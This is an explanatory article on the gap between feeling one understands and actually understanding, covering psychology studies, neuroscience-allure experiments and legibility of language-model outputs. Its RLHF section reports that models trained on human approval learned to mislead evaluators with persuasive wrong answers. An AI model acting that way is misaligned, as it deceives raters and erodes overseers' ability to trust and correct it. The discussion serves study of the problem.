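# Optimizing for perceived understandability and the illusion of comprehension

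## What is the difference between seeming understandable and being understood?

Perceived understandability is how understandable people say or feel something is. Actual understanding is what they can do after studying it, such as answer a question about its subject or find a mistake in it. Psychologists and education researchers have measured the gap between the two since at least the early 1980s, often with textbook-style passages and recorded lessons. The gap now also matters in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models (the programs behind chatbots) partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and a person can judge an answer clear without understanding it.

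A physics lesson shows the difference at its simplest. Someone throws a ball into the air; once it has left the hand, which forces act on it? Leaving air resistance aside, only gravity does. Many students think otherwise: they believe that a force from the hand stays with the ball and fades as it climbs. Derek Muller, then a physics education researcher at the University of Sydney, put questions like this to students, showed them a video that explained the correct physics, and put the same questions to them again. According to THE Journal's *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (2015), the students called the video "clear", "concise" and "easy to understand", and they were highly confident in their answers. They had got about 6 of 26 questions right before the video, and they did about as badly after it. (The article is a short summary for teachers and gives no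 number of students.)

### Artifacts and legibility

An artifact is anything a system produces for people to inspect, such as an answer, a proof, a program, an explanation or a research paper. People made Muller's video, but viewers have to make sense of it as a finished product, much as they would a chatbot's explanation of Newton's laws.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow an artifact and check it correctly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied language models that write out solutions to grade-school math problems. They call outputs legible to people if people accept the correct ones and are not fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. By that standard, a smooth, confident, wrong solution that readers accept counts against legibility.

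A solution can also be correct without being legible. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach right answers, its accuracy rose, but people working under time pressure found its solutions difficult to evaluate. Keeping the solutions checkable meant giving up some of that accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) were still looking for ways to reduce it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

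Readers can follow a piece of work without understanding it. A person can check every line of a proof and still be unable to say why the theorem holds or use the same method elsewhere.

### How researchers measure each one

Perceived understandability is easy to measure by asking readers. Participants in *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) read summaries of scientific work and rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how clear the writing was, how complex it was and how much of it they had understood. All three ratings, including the one for understanding, record participants' impressions.

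Actual understanding takes a test. Researchers have four main kinds.

- Prediction: the person forecasts what will happen in a case they have not seen. In research on AI explanations this is called simulatability, meaning how well someone can predict a system's behavior on new cases after seeing its explanations.
- Explanation in one's own words: the person has to produce the account and cannot merely recognize it. Jolly and Chang (2018), in *The Flatland Fallacy*, describe earlier experiments in which people overestimated their knowledge of how, say, a quartz watch works until someone asked them to spell it out. Psychologists call this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.
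- Transfer: the person applies what they learned to a new situation. In one of Muller's 26-question tests the video stated the answers to 12 questions outright, while the other 14 required students to use the principles on cases that the video had not covered. Someone with a good memory and no grasp of the physics could still do well on the 12.
- Error-finding: the person looks for what is wrong. For computer code this can mean hunting for bugs, and researchers may also ask people to trace what the program does or summarize its purpose.

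These tests also have weaknesses. *Readability Research* (2021), a review, describes comprehension as a standard metric without a standard instrument, and warns that practiced students can guess the answers to formulaic questions. For example, a question asking whether Heraclitus of Ephesus was famous for philosophy, textiles, skateboarding or painting measures very little. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) used nine questions to test whether lay people understood rules for judging if an algorithm treats groups fairly. Across 349 sets of answers, the test had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.38. This statistic measures how consistent the questions in a test are with one another, and researchers usually want about 0.7. The team had to drop the worst questions before it could trust the scores. After that, people who answered a free-response question correctly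 averaged 0.83 of the maximum score, against 0.52 for those who answered it incorrectly, which is some evidence that the two methods were measuring the same thing.

*Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities* (2024) compared several measures and found that comprehension questions worked best with these readers and difficulty ratings worked worst. One likely reason is that some readers lost motivation and stopped reading. An experimenter can spot this from their answers to comprehension questions, which are no better than random guessing, but their difficulty ratings can look like any other reader's.

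### Three failures that look alike

Much confusion comes from treating as one problem three things that can go wrong separately.

People may fail to understand a correct explanation. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, showed this on a larger scale than the study in THE Journal. They randomly assigned physics students to watch one of four videos on Newton's first two laws and analyzed results from 364 of them. Among the 91 students who watched a concise lecture, the median score rose from 8 to 9 out of 26. Among the 92 who watched a student and a tutor discuss common misconceptions, it rose from 8.5 to 16. Correctness can't explain the difference, because all four videos contained the same accurate physics, and physics educators had checked the scripts. The students worked unsupervised online, so some may have had help, but random assignment should have spread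 that evenly. Muller and Sharma (2012), in *Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations*, concluded from several years of such studies that misconceptions give students "a false sense of knowing", so they put less effort into learning.

A reader may instead accept a wrong artifact. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 psychology students short texts, some of which ended in a contradiction. One passage described how erratic American political opinion had become, then ended by offering an explanation for "this stability". The students were told to look for contradictions and could reread as much as they liked. Still, 29 of 47 readers missed the contradiction in the hardest version, which had two introductory paragraphs and phrased the contradiction as though it were new information.

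Readers may also misjudge their own understanding. Glenberg and colleagues had each student rate how well they had understood the text, from 1 to 4. Of the 29 readers who missed the contradiction, 24 rated their understanding at 3 or 4, and the experimenters reserved the term "illusion of knowing" for this group. The other five gave themselves a 2, so they had not badly misjudged their understanding. The frequency of the illusion depended heavily on how the experimenters built the text. Only 3 of 47 readers showed it when the text was a single paragraph and the contradiction was phrased as a reference back to something already stated. The experimenters suggested that readers assume they are following until they run into a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A fluently written contradiction may therefore go unnoticed.

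Psychologists call the match between confidence and demonstrable knowledge calibration, and they measure it by comparing confidence judgments with test performance (*Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, 2025). *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension* reports poor calibration whether the test asks readers to make inferences, recognize exact wording or recognize ideas, so the mismatch does not seem to come from one kind of test. Presentation can also affect calibration. Fenesi et al. compared versions of a multimedia lesson and found that an audio version and a "redundant" version produced similar actual understanding, but learners with the redundant version thought they had understood more than they had.

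The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A more accurate AI system gives readers fewer wrong outputs to accept, but it doesn't help a student who watches a correct video and learns almost nothing from it. Telling people to be less confident may improve their calibration without teaching them anything about the subject.

### Training on ratings, and choosing by them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model stands in for the raters because training involves far more outputs than people could read. Training therefore raises the preference that the reward model predicts,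 and ordinarily nobody checks what raters could do with an answer after reading it.

Selecting among finished outputs doesn't change the person or system that produced them. A system might write fifty versions of an explanation, a person or another model scores them, and readers see only the top one. A journal that accepts one submission in five is also selecting. Training and selection both use judgments as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Optimizing a proxy too hard leads to over-optimization, where the proxy stops tracking the goal. This is often called Goodhart's law.

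To see whether evaluators are catching mistakes, one needs the false positive rate: the share of wrong or unsound artifacts that an evaluator accepts as right or sound. Suppose an evaluator reads 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong, and accepts 54 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The false positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Suppose that the developers then retrain the model and it gives another 100 answers, again 60 right and 40 wrong, but more persuasively written. The evaluator now accepts 57 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Approval has gone from 64 answers to 81, the false positive rate from 25% to 60%, and the model is no more accurate than it was. (The denominator is the number of wrong answers. Among the 81 accepted answers, about 30% are wrong, which is a different quantity.)

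Anyone who looked only at approval would call the second model an improvement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found this pattern in real models. After RLHF, approval rose and correctness barely changed, while evaluators approved wrong outputs substantially more often. On programming tasks, their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The researchers could measure this only because they knew which outputs were wrong, and users of a deployed chatbot usually don't.

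### Who meets the problem

People who rate chatbot answers encounter the gap between seeming understandable and being understood most directly, since a wrong answer they accept can become part of the signal for the next round of training. Readers of AI explanations encounter it too. When a bank's software gives a loan officer reasons for turning down an applicant, the reasons may read well but leave the officer with no idea what the software would do with the next applicant. Peer reviewers have to judge soundness, meaning whether a paper's conclusions follow from work that was actually done, and done correctly. They normally see the finished manuscript and seldom rerun the experiments, so they have difficulty telling a good paper from a well-written account of work that went wrong or never took place.

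Designers of open-ended systems, which keep generating new artifacts without a fixed goal, face a less familiar version of the problem. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended if its artifacts are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ after seeing every artifact up to time $t$. The system is learnable if $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t < t' < T$, which means that seeing more past artifacts makes future ones easier to predict. It is novel if, whenever the observer stops learning, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Whether a system is open-ended therefore depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A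 mouse might find the designs novel but could not grasp the principles, a student of aerospace engineering could learn from them, and a superintelligent alien might understand them and find nothing new.

Learnability in this sense is a prediction test, so it belongs with actual understanding. Testing every artifact on real people would be slow, and Hughes and colleagues suggest a "proxy observer" inside the system, which could use a language model's estimate of what people find novel and interesting. That estimate is much closer to a rating, and a system guided by it could drift toward artifacts that only look learnable. They also argue that people need to understand at least part of what such a system creates in order to oversee it, and that once its artifacts are beyond what human observers can understand, the system is no longer open-ended for them. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025),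 in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the same definition and add that later artifacts keep getting harder to predict, so a person who has correctly judged today's artifacts safe has limited grounds for judging later ones safe.

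## How far do people overestimate their own understanding?

On average, people moderately overestimate their understanding, most reliably of how things work. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, can openers and other familiar things, had them write explanations, and then asked them to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower on average, and Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers have since reported it in children, in university graduates and in people's views on government policy, but they disagree about its causes and about how much of the drop in ratings comes from people actually discovering their ignorance.

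### The 2002 experiments

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure, in which participants first learned to use a 7-point scale. They read examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding so that everyone had some idea of what a 1, a 4 or a 7 meant.

1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step had to cause the next.
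3. They answered a diagnostic question about each of the four, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants re-rated their understanding of the four items on the same scale as they went along. Someone who starts with a 5 for the zipper might write that the slider pushes the teeth together, then notice they can't say why the teeth stay locked.

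The first experiment was small, with 16 Yale students. Johnson and colleagues later calculated the size of the effect from the averages and spreads in the second and third experiments, and Gaviria and Corredor give their result as a Cohen's *d* of 0.49. This means the average rating dropped by about half the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average first rating would have been higher than about 69% of the later ones. The difference is clear, but many people's ratings barely moved.

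An experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Rozenblit and Keil could use fewer because they compared each person's later ratings with that person's earlier ones.

The drop also compares two self-reports, so it doesn't measure the gap between perceived and actual understanding. Someone whose rating falls from 5 to 4 may deserve a 2, in which case the drop understates the illusion. Someone else may understand a can opener well but write badly, and rate themselves too low after struggling to explain it.

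### Facts, recipes and film plots

Rozenblit and Keil also ran versions of the experiment on facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and narratives (such as the plots of films). People overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of any of these. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, the original effect was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and narratives.

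The comparison matters because psychologists already knew that people are overconfident about many things, from their recall of memorized material to their financial decisions. If general overconfidence alone explained the falling ratings, people should have overrated how well they understood making pasta as much as how well they understood zippers. And if being asked twice were enough to make people cautious, they should have lowered both ratings.

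One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check some kinds of knowledge more easily than others. Someone asked for the capital of Hungary either comes up with a name or doesn't, and anyone who has cooked pasta knows how it turned out. Explanations have no such obvious test. People can feel able to explain how a zipper works without ever having tried, and few are ever asked to. Keil's review *Folkscience* (2003) likewise attributed the illusion to properties that distinguish explanatory understanding from other kinds of knowledge.

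The comparison is imperfect, because adults probably know how to cook pasta better than they know how a sewing machine works, so they have less to overestimate. The finding supports the claim that the illusion is strongest for explanations, but it doesn't show that people judge their other knowledge accurately. Ratings for country capitals still fell a little.

### Bicycles, children and experts

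Testing what people can do avoids the trouble with self-ratings. In 2006, the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw a bicycle. Most of them, including many experts, got the layout of the pedals, chain and frame wrong, as Zemla and Corral (2024) recount in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Poor drawing skills can't fully explain this, since people also made mistakes when they only had to identify the correct arrangement. "I think I know less than I thought," one participant commented after drawing a bicycle.

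An older study found similar mistakes about coins. Nickerson and Adams showed people fifteen drawings of a US penny, only one of which was accurate, and fewer than half picked it out, though they had handled pennies for most of their lives. Zemla and Corral suggest that familiar objects are easy to think about, and that people take this ease as a sign that they know the details. The missing details rarely cause trouble in practice. For example, a cyclist who can't draw a bicycle frame can still ride, and can see when the chain has come off.

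Children show the illusion too. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and found that the second and fourth graders overestimated how well they understood devices. Adults also rated the children's explanations, so the study did not rely only on the children's self-ratings.

Fisher and Keil found that people with undergraduate degrees overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Gaviria and Corredor take this as evidence that vague everyday theories can't be the only source of the illusion, and that what people have learned also affects it. A graduate may remember having once understood thermodynamics, or may feel that a physics graduate ought to. The result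 for everyday topics is hard to reconcile with the 2002 experiments, in which Yale students overrated their understanding of everyday devices, so the pattern for experts is not settled.

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue from cases rather than experiments that professional scientists are subject to the same illusion. In one case, from the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but the verbal reason he gave for it was wrong and would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues conclude more generally that when a model predicts well, scientists can come to believe they know why it does.

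### What people mistake for understanding

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people overrate their own understanding. The first is that they confuse what a thing does with how it works. "How does this work?" is an ambiguous question in English. Someone who asks it while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Someone who can use a ballpoint pen may therefore rate their understanding of "how a ballpoint pen works" highly, thinking only of clicking the top and writing.

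Rozenblit and Keil tested whether the illusion comes from confusing what something does with how it works. They asked people about natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no designed function to confuse with their mechanism. The illusion still appeared. It was somewhat larger for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor.

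Zemla and Corral suspected that it was a bigger one. In their first experiment, 329 undergraduates rated how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler, a kite and an air fryer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half saw each device whole, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with the hood up or a stapler in six pieces. Both groups answered the same question about the same devices, so the devices were equally complicated for both. Ratings averaged 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with exposed parts. The group that saw whole devices rated its understanding higher on 40 of the 41, and the two groups hardly differed on the other, a spray bottle.

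The second experiment used no pictures. Students answered true-or-false questions that tested either mechanical knowledge or knowledge of function, and were not told whether they were right. Those who answered the mechanical questions then rated their understanding of devices lower.

A gap of more than a full point is large for a change of picture. But Zemla and Corral did not compare these ratings with a test of how well each student could explain the devices, so we can't tell which group judged its understanding more accurately. A student who read the question as "do you know how to use a stapler?" and answered 7 was not under an illusion. A stapler in pieces may also look more complicated than people expected. The experiment does show that self-rated understanding depends heavily on what people see when they answer.

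A second proposed cause is confusion between levels of explanation. People often know a causal story in outline and mistake this for knowing the details. In Gaviria and Corredor's example, a person may know which natural disasters are associated with climate change and assume that they understand climate change, without being able to say how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. Alter and colleagues found that people judged themselves more accurately when asked about the lower level. Participants who rated their understanding of how the *parts* of a ballpoint pen enable it to work showed a smaller illusion than those who rated their understanding of how a pen works.

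Alter and colleagues also tried to put people in an abstract or a concrete frame of mind beforehand by having them explain either why or how they did things like driving a car or getting dressed. This changed the size of the illusion but not the first ratings, so the difference must have come from the later ratings. That counts against the idea that abstract thinking inflates people's initial confidence. Zemla and Corral reply that people explaining how they drive a car list actions without mentioning the engine, so the exercise may never have directed anyone toward mechanisms.

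The third proposal is that visible parts make people overestimate their understanding. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out on the spot how the pedals turn the wheel, and may mistake this for knowledge they already had. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. This is only a correlation, and Zemla and Corral point out that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may actually be easier to understand. When Zemla and Corral held the device constant and exposed its insides, ratings went down. Visible parts may reassure people when they are few and familiar, but lower their confidence when removing a casing reveals parts they didn't expect.

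In a review, Keil adds that people rely on a division of mental labor. Most of us have only rough expectations about how a thing works, but we know who could fill in the rest. We overestimate our understanding when we confuse what we know with what others know. In other research, people believed they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, and access to the internet has a similar effect.

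### Memory, attention and reflection

Some people overestimate their understanding more than others, and researchers have tried to explain the difference by how carefully people think. A common measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, Zemla and Corral asked how much crackers cost if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people say 50 cents, but the answer is 25 cents. Fernbach and colleagues found that people who scored higher on this test overestimated their understanding of commercial products less.

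Gaviria and Corredor tested whether interfering with careful thinking would enlarge the illusion. They recruited 262 college students, analyzed 255 of them, and asked about events in their country's history. The students were split into four groups, which differed in whether the topics were ones people consider more or less embarrassing not to know about, and in whether students made their first ratings under high or low mental load. Under high load, they had to remember a pattern of dots on a 3-by-3 grid and a set of syllables, with added time pressure. In earlier research using the dot task, people under high load solved 3% of problems that called for careful reasoning, compared with 16% under low load.

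Neither change had a direct effect on the illusion. The same two researchers had earlier found that people overrated themselves more on topics where knowledge seemed socially desirable, and they had expected to find this again. They had planned a sample large enough to detect effects of about the size they expected, so a large effect of load seems unlikely, though they could have missed a small one.

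In a further analysis, high load went with worse performance on the memory tasks, and students who did worse on those tasks showed a larger illusion. Students who reasoned more analytically showed a smaller one. Gaviria and Corredor label this analysis exploratory, meaning that they looked for the pattern only after seeing the data. A strained memory may leave people less able to check whether they know something. But students who weren't paying much attention would produce much the same pattern, because they would also forget the dots and rate their knowledge carelessly. The researchers excluded seven students with extremely low scores, which removes the worst cases of inattention but not the milder ones.

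### Could the drop come from asking twice?

Any experiment that asks the same question before and after invites two objections.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high measurements to be followed by lower ones, because part of what made them high was chance. If the experimenters had picked the four items each participant felt most confident about, the second ratings would have fallen even if nobody had learned anything. When items are chosen without regard to the first ratings, chance errors upward and downward should roughly cancel. The comparisons across topics also count against regression as the explanation for the drop, since chance errors should lower ratings for procedures as much as for mechanisms. Better evidence comes from a study of political policies by Fernbach and colleagues. Some participants explained how a policy would work and others listed reasons for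 it, before everyone rated their understanding again. Ratings fell significantly only among those who explained.

The other objection is that participants guess what the experimenter wants. Someone who has just written a poor explanation of how a zipper works may take being asked the original question again as a hint to lower their rating. The comparison with listing reasons helps here, as both groups answered twice. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, Zeveney and Marsh (2016) also tied the drop to producing an explanation, and found that merely thinking about the topic was not enough. They studied mental disorders, for which the drop was smaller. These controls help but don't fully answer the objection, because failing at an explanation is a much more obvious hint than writing a list of reasons.

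Rozenblit and Keil warned people that they would be tested. The warning made the drop in their confidence smaller, but "the drop was still significant—the illusion held", as quoted in a post on the blog Skeptophilia. So some of the initial confidence comes from answering casually when nothing is at stake, and some of it remains even when people expect a test.

Psychologists had assumed for two decades that explaining something lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it shows them the gaps in their knowledge of that thing. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) challenges this account. In three preregistered studies, people explained one phenomenon and then rated their understanding of others. Those who had tried to explain how a zipper works went on to report knowing less about how snow forms, and it made no difference which phenomenon people had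 explained.

Explaining a zipper can't reveal a gap in what someone knows about snow, so a lower rating for snow afterwards would need another explanation. People may draw a general conclusion from their failure, much as a student who fails one practice exam worries about the next subject. They may also learn what the experimenter means by "understand" and apply that stricter meaning from then on, which would fit Zemla and Corral's results. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz proposed something similar in 2011, that people misunderstand the first rating question. However, participants in the classic experiment see worked examples of what each rating means before they rate anything, which should make the question clear. Apparently the examples clarify it less well than trying to write an explanation does. A general wish to please the experimenter would also produce the same result.

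On any of these readings, the first rating is a poor measure of what people can explain. If people must fail to explain a zipper before they can use the scale properly, their first rating was too high by the researchers' own standard. The 2023 studies do weaken the idea that a lower second rating accurately reflects what someone knows about that particular topic. A general loss of confidence could push the second rating below the person's actual understanding, and only a test of that understanding would show it.

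### Political opinions

Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied the idea to politics. They suspected that people hold extreme views on complex policies partly because they don't realize how oversimplified their understanding of those policies is. In the first two experiments, people who had to explain in detail how a policy would bring about its effects then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. In the second experiment, people who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing a policy changed neither their ratings nor their positions. In the third, people were given the chance to donate money, and those who had explained a policy donated less.

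Asking people to explain a policy attracted attention as a possible easy remedy for polarization. The idea rests on two claims that need separate evidence. Researchers have replicated the first, that explaining a policy lowers people's ratings of their own understanding. The evidence is weaker for the second, that lower ratings lead to milder opinions. Humiston writes in an MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, that the moderating effect "has failed to consistently replicate".

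Someone might admit to not understanding a policy and keep the same opinion of it because they care about its goal or trust the party that proposed it, neither of which depends on knowing how the policy works. Opinions on issues people consider important may also be the hardest to change, since Fisher and Keil found that people were more likely to overestimate the quality of their arguments on those issues. Humiston hoped that people who had discovered the limits of their understanding would at least be more open to persuasion, but as the title of the thesis indicates, the exercise can make them less open to it.

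## What makes a weak explanation feel satisfying?

People often like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with how much it explains. In experiments, people have rated explanations more highly when they were longer, listed more causes, referred needlessly to the brain, or gave a name to the thing being explained, even though these additions gave them nothing more to understand. Statements that are easy to read can also seem truer. Most of these effects are small, and on average people still prefer good explanations to bad ones.

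The clearest case is the seductive allure effect, in which people give higher ratings to explanations that include irrelevant technical detail, typically neuroscience. Frank Keil, who helped identify the illusion of explanatory depth, was one of the five researchers who first demonstrated this effect.

### Neuroscience that explains nothing

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of 18 findings from psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when 50% do.

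The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves. This is circular because it restates the finding without explaining it.

The researchers then made a second version of each explanation by adding to both the claim that brain scans show the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge. This claim gives an approximate location in the brain without explaining why knowing a fact would make anyone overestimate how many others know it. Experts confirmed that the neuroscience was irrelevant to the explanations.

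So there were four versions of each explanation, and people rated how satisfying they found them from −3 to +3. The first group were 81 novices. Each novice rated both good and circular explanations, but saw them either all with neuroscience or all without it. Their average ratings were:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

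Adding neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations by nearly 0.9 points, from unsatisfying to slightly better than neutral, but barely changed the ratings of good ones. This cut the gap between them by more than half.

The second group, 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience, also found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience. The third group was 48 experts who had, or were working toward, advanced degrees in cognitive neuroscience or cognitive psychology. For them, the neuroscience did not make the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made the good ones less satisfying. The experts presumably knew what a brain-based explanation would have to contain and noticed that these lacked it. One class was apparently not enough to teach the students this, though 22 people is a small group.

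The explanations with neuroscience were always longer, so people may have liked the length rather than the neuroscience. The extra text may also have only hidden the circularity, as The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out.

### How well the effect has held up

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested the objection that explanations with neuroscience appeal to people only because they are longer. They shortened the explanations with neuroscience to the length of the plain ones, and lengthened the plain ones with superfluous psychology. More than 300 students and online workers rated the results on a seven-point scale. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34, against 0.11 without it, and long explanations averaged 0.34, against 0.12 for short ones. The two effects were independent,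 so length could not account for the appeal of neuroscience. Each raised ratings by about a fifth of a point, while good explanations were rated 0.71 points higher than circular ones.

Their second experiment bears on the other objection. People saw a good and a circular explanation of the same finding and chose the more satisfying one or called them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, but in 51.7% when only the circular one did. One participant thought an explanation seemed "more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". But when both explanations contained neuroscience, people chose the good one 72.0% of the time. If the added text worked mainly by hiding circularity, they should have chosen the good one less often than they did without neuroscience. The drop when only the circular explanation mentioned the brain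 came mostly from undergraduates, and among online workers it was not statistically significant.

The effect looked weaker in a German classroom. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students, collected between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation. On average, students rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest, followed by the good one with neuroscience, with both circular ones well below. The paper gives two different sets of averages, but the order is the same in both. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern only became stable after about 400 students. The experiment was part of a lecture on good scientific practice, which may have made students more skeptical.

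Väth and colleagues then ran an online study in which 430 people, ranging from those with no high school diploma to professors of neuroscience, gave 1,624 ratings. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. Unlike in 2008, it did not help circular explanations significantly more than good ones. One reason may be that Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in a separate sentence. The 2015 experiments had found little effect for the one item written that way, perhaps because readers could see that the sentence did not connect to the rest.

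Some people in the online study also barely distinguished explanations from restatements. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, but even some experienced academics gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and circular explanations, so an experiment that uses only a few findings can easily give a misleading result.

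Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis combined 60 experiments on non-experts, with about 13,000 observations. On average, adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies with null results seem to be missing from the literature, and because Bennett and McLaughlin used the version with the most neuroscience when an experiment had several.

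The effect of irrelevant neuroscience also depended on what people were asked. It was 0.28 standard deviations for ratings of satisfaction, quality and self-reported understanding, but only 0.09 for whether people found the material convincing or agreed with it. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this difference after seeing the data, so it needs confirming. Irrelevant neuroscience may increase people's feeling of understanding more than it changes their beliefs.

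In an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah, adding irrelevant neuroscience to a psychology article raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect. It made no difference to whether they could find a flaw in the research.

### Brain images

The evidence for an effect of brain images is much weaker than the evidence for an effect of neuroscience text, although the two are often discussed together. McCabe and Castel published three experiments on brain images in 2008, which Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017) summarize in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*. In the first, people thought the reasoning in an article was better when it came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph. The second replaced the bar graph with a complicated map of brain activity, to check whether people were just impressed by a complex picture,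 and they still rated the reasoning higher with the brain image. In the third, readers of a real BBC article were more willing to accept that brain scans can detect lies when the article included a brain image.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the work in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the estimated benefit of a brain image was about 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, reviewed the research and found little support for the claim that brain images have an outsized influence. They added that a brain image can contain information that a bar graph lacks, and in that case people aren't wrong to find it more persuasive.

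Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings, and that adding an image to the text raised them no further. Since McCabe and Castel's articles were already about neuroscience, adding an image to them may have had little further effect.

### Why irrelevant neuroscience appeals to people

One explanation is that people defer to neuroscience because they regard it as a serious science, so they think better of explanations that mention it. In experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings, but adding irrelevant social psychology did not.

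Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, proposed a broader account, in which people may like any explanation that appeals to a lower-level science. A lower-level science deals with smaller parts or more basic processes, as neuroscience does compared with psychology, or chemistry compared with biology. The researchers tested this with 259 people and 24 findings from six sciences. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads more when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that they are territorial and bob their heads as a threat, and the circular one was that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. Some participants saw versions that ended with a sentence linking aggression to testosterone.

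Explanations that mentioned the lower-level science averaged 1.26, against 1.04 for versions of similar length that didn't. When each science was analyzed separately, the benefit was statistically significant only in psychology. It was marginal in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and it reversed in social science, where people preferred explanations without the added psychology. The results suggest that people generally like lower-level explanations, but neuroscience seems to have some appeal of its own. Participants also rated neuroscience above physics, chemistry and biology on a combined score for rigor, difficulty and prestige.

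The extra sentence about testosterone may improve the lizard explanation a little, whatever the experts say. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, avoided this problem by not showing people any explanations. They gave 82 people descriptions of findings and asked which methods, such as analyzing neural activity or chemical composition, would help to explain them. People mostly chose methods from the same field or the one just below it, so they didn't think physics was the best way to explain everything. The pattern was especially strong for psychology and neuroscience. This fits both accounts, since people could think neuroscience is the right level for explaining psychology and also be too impressed by it.

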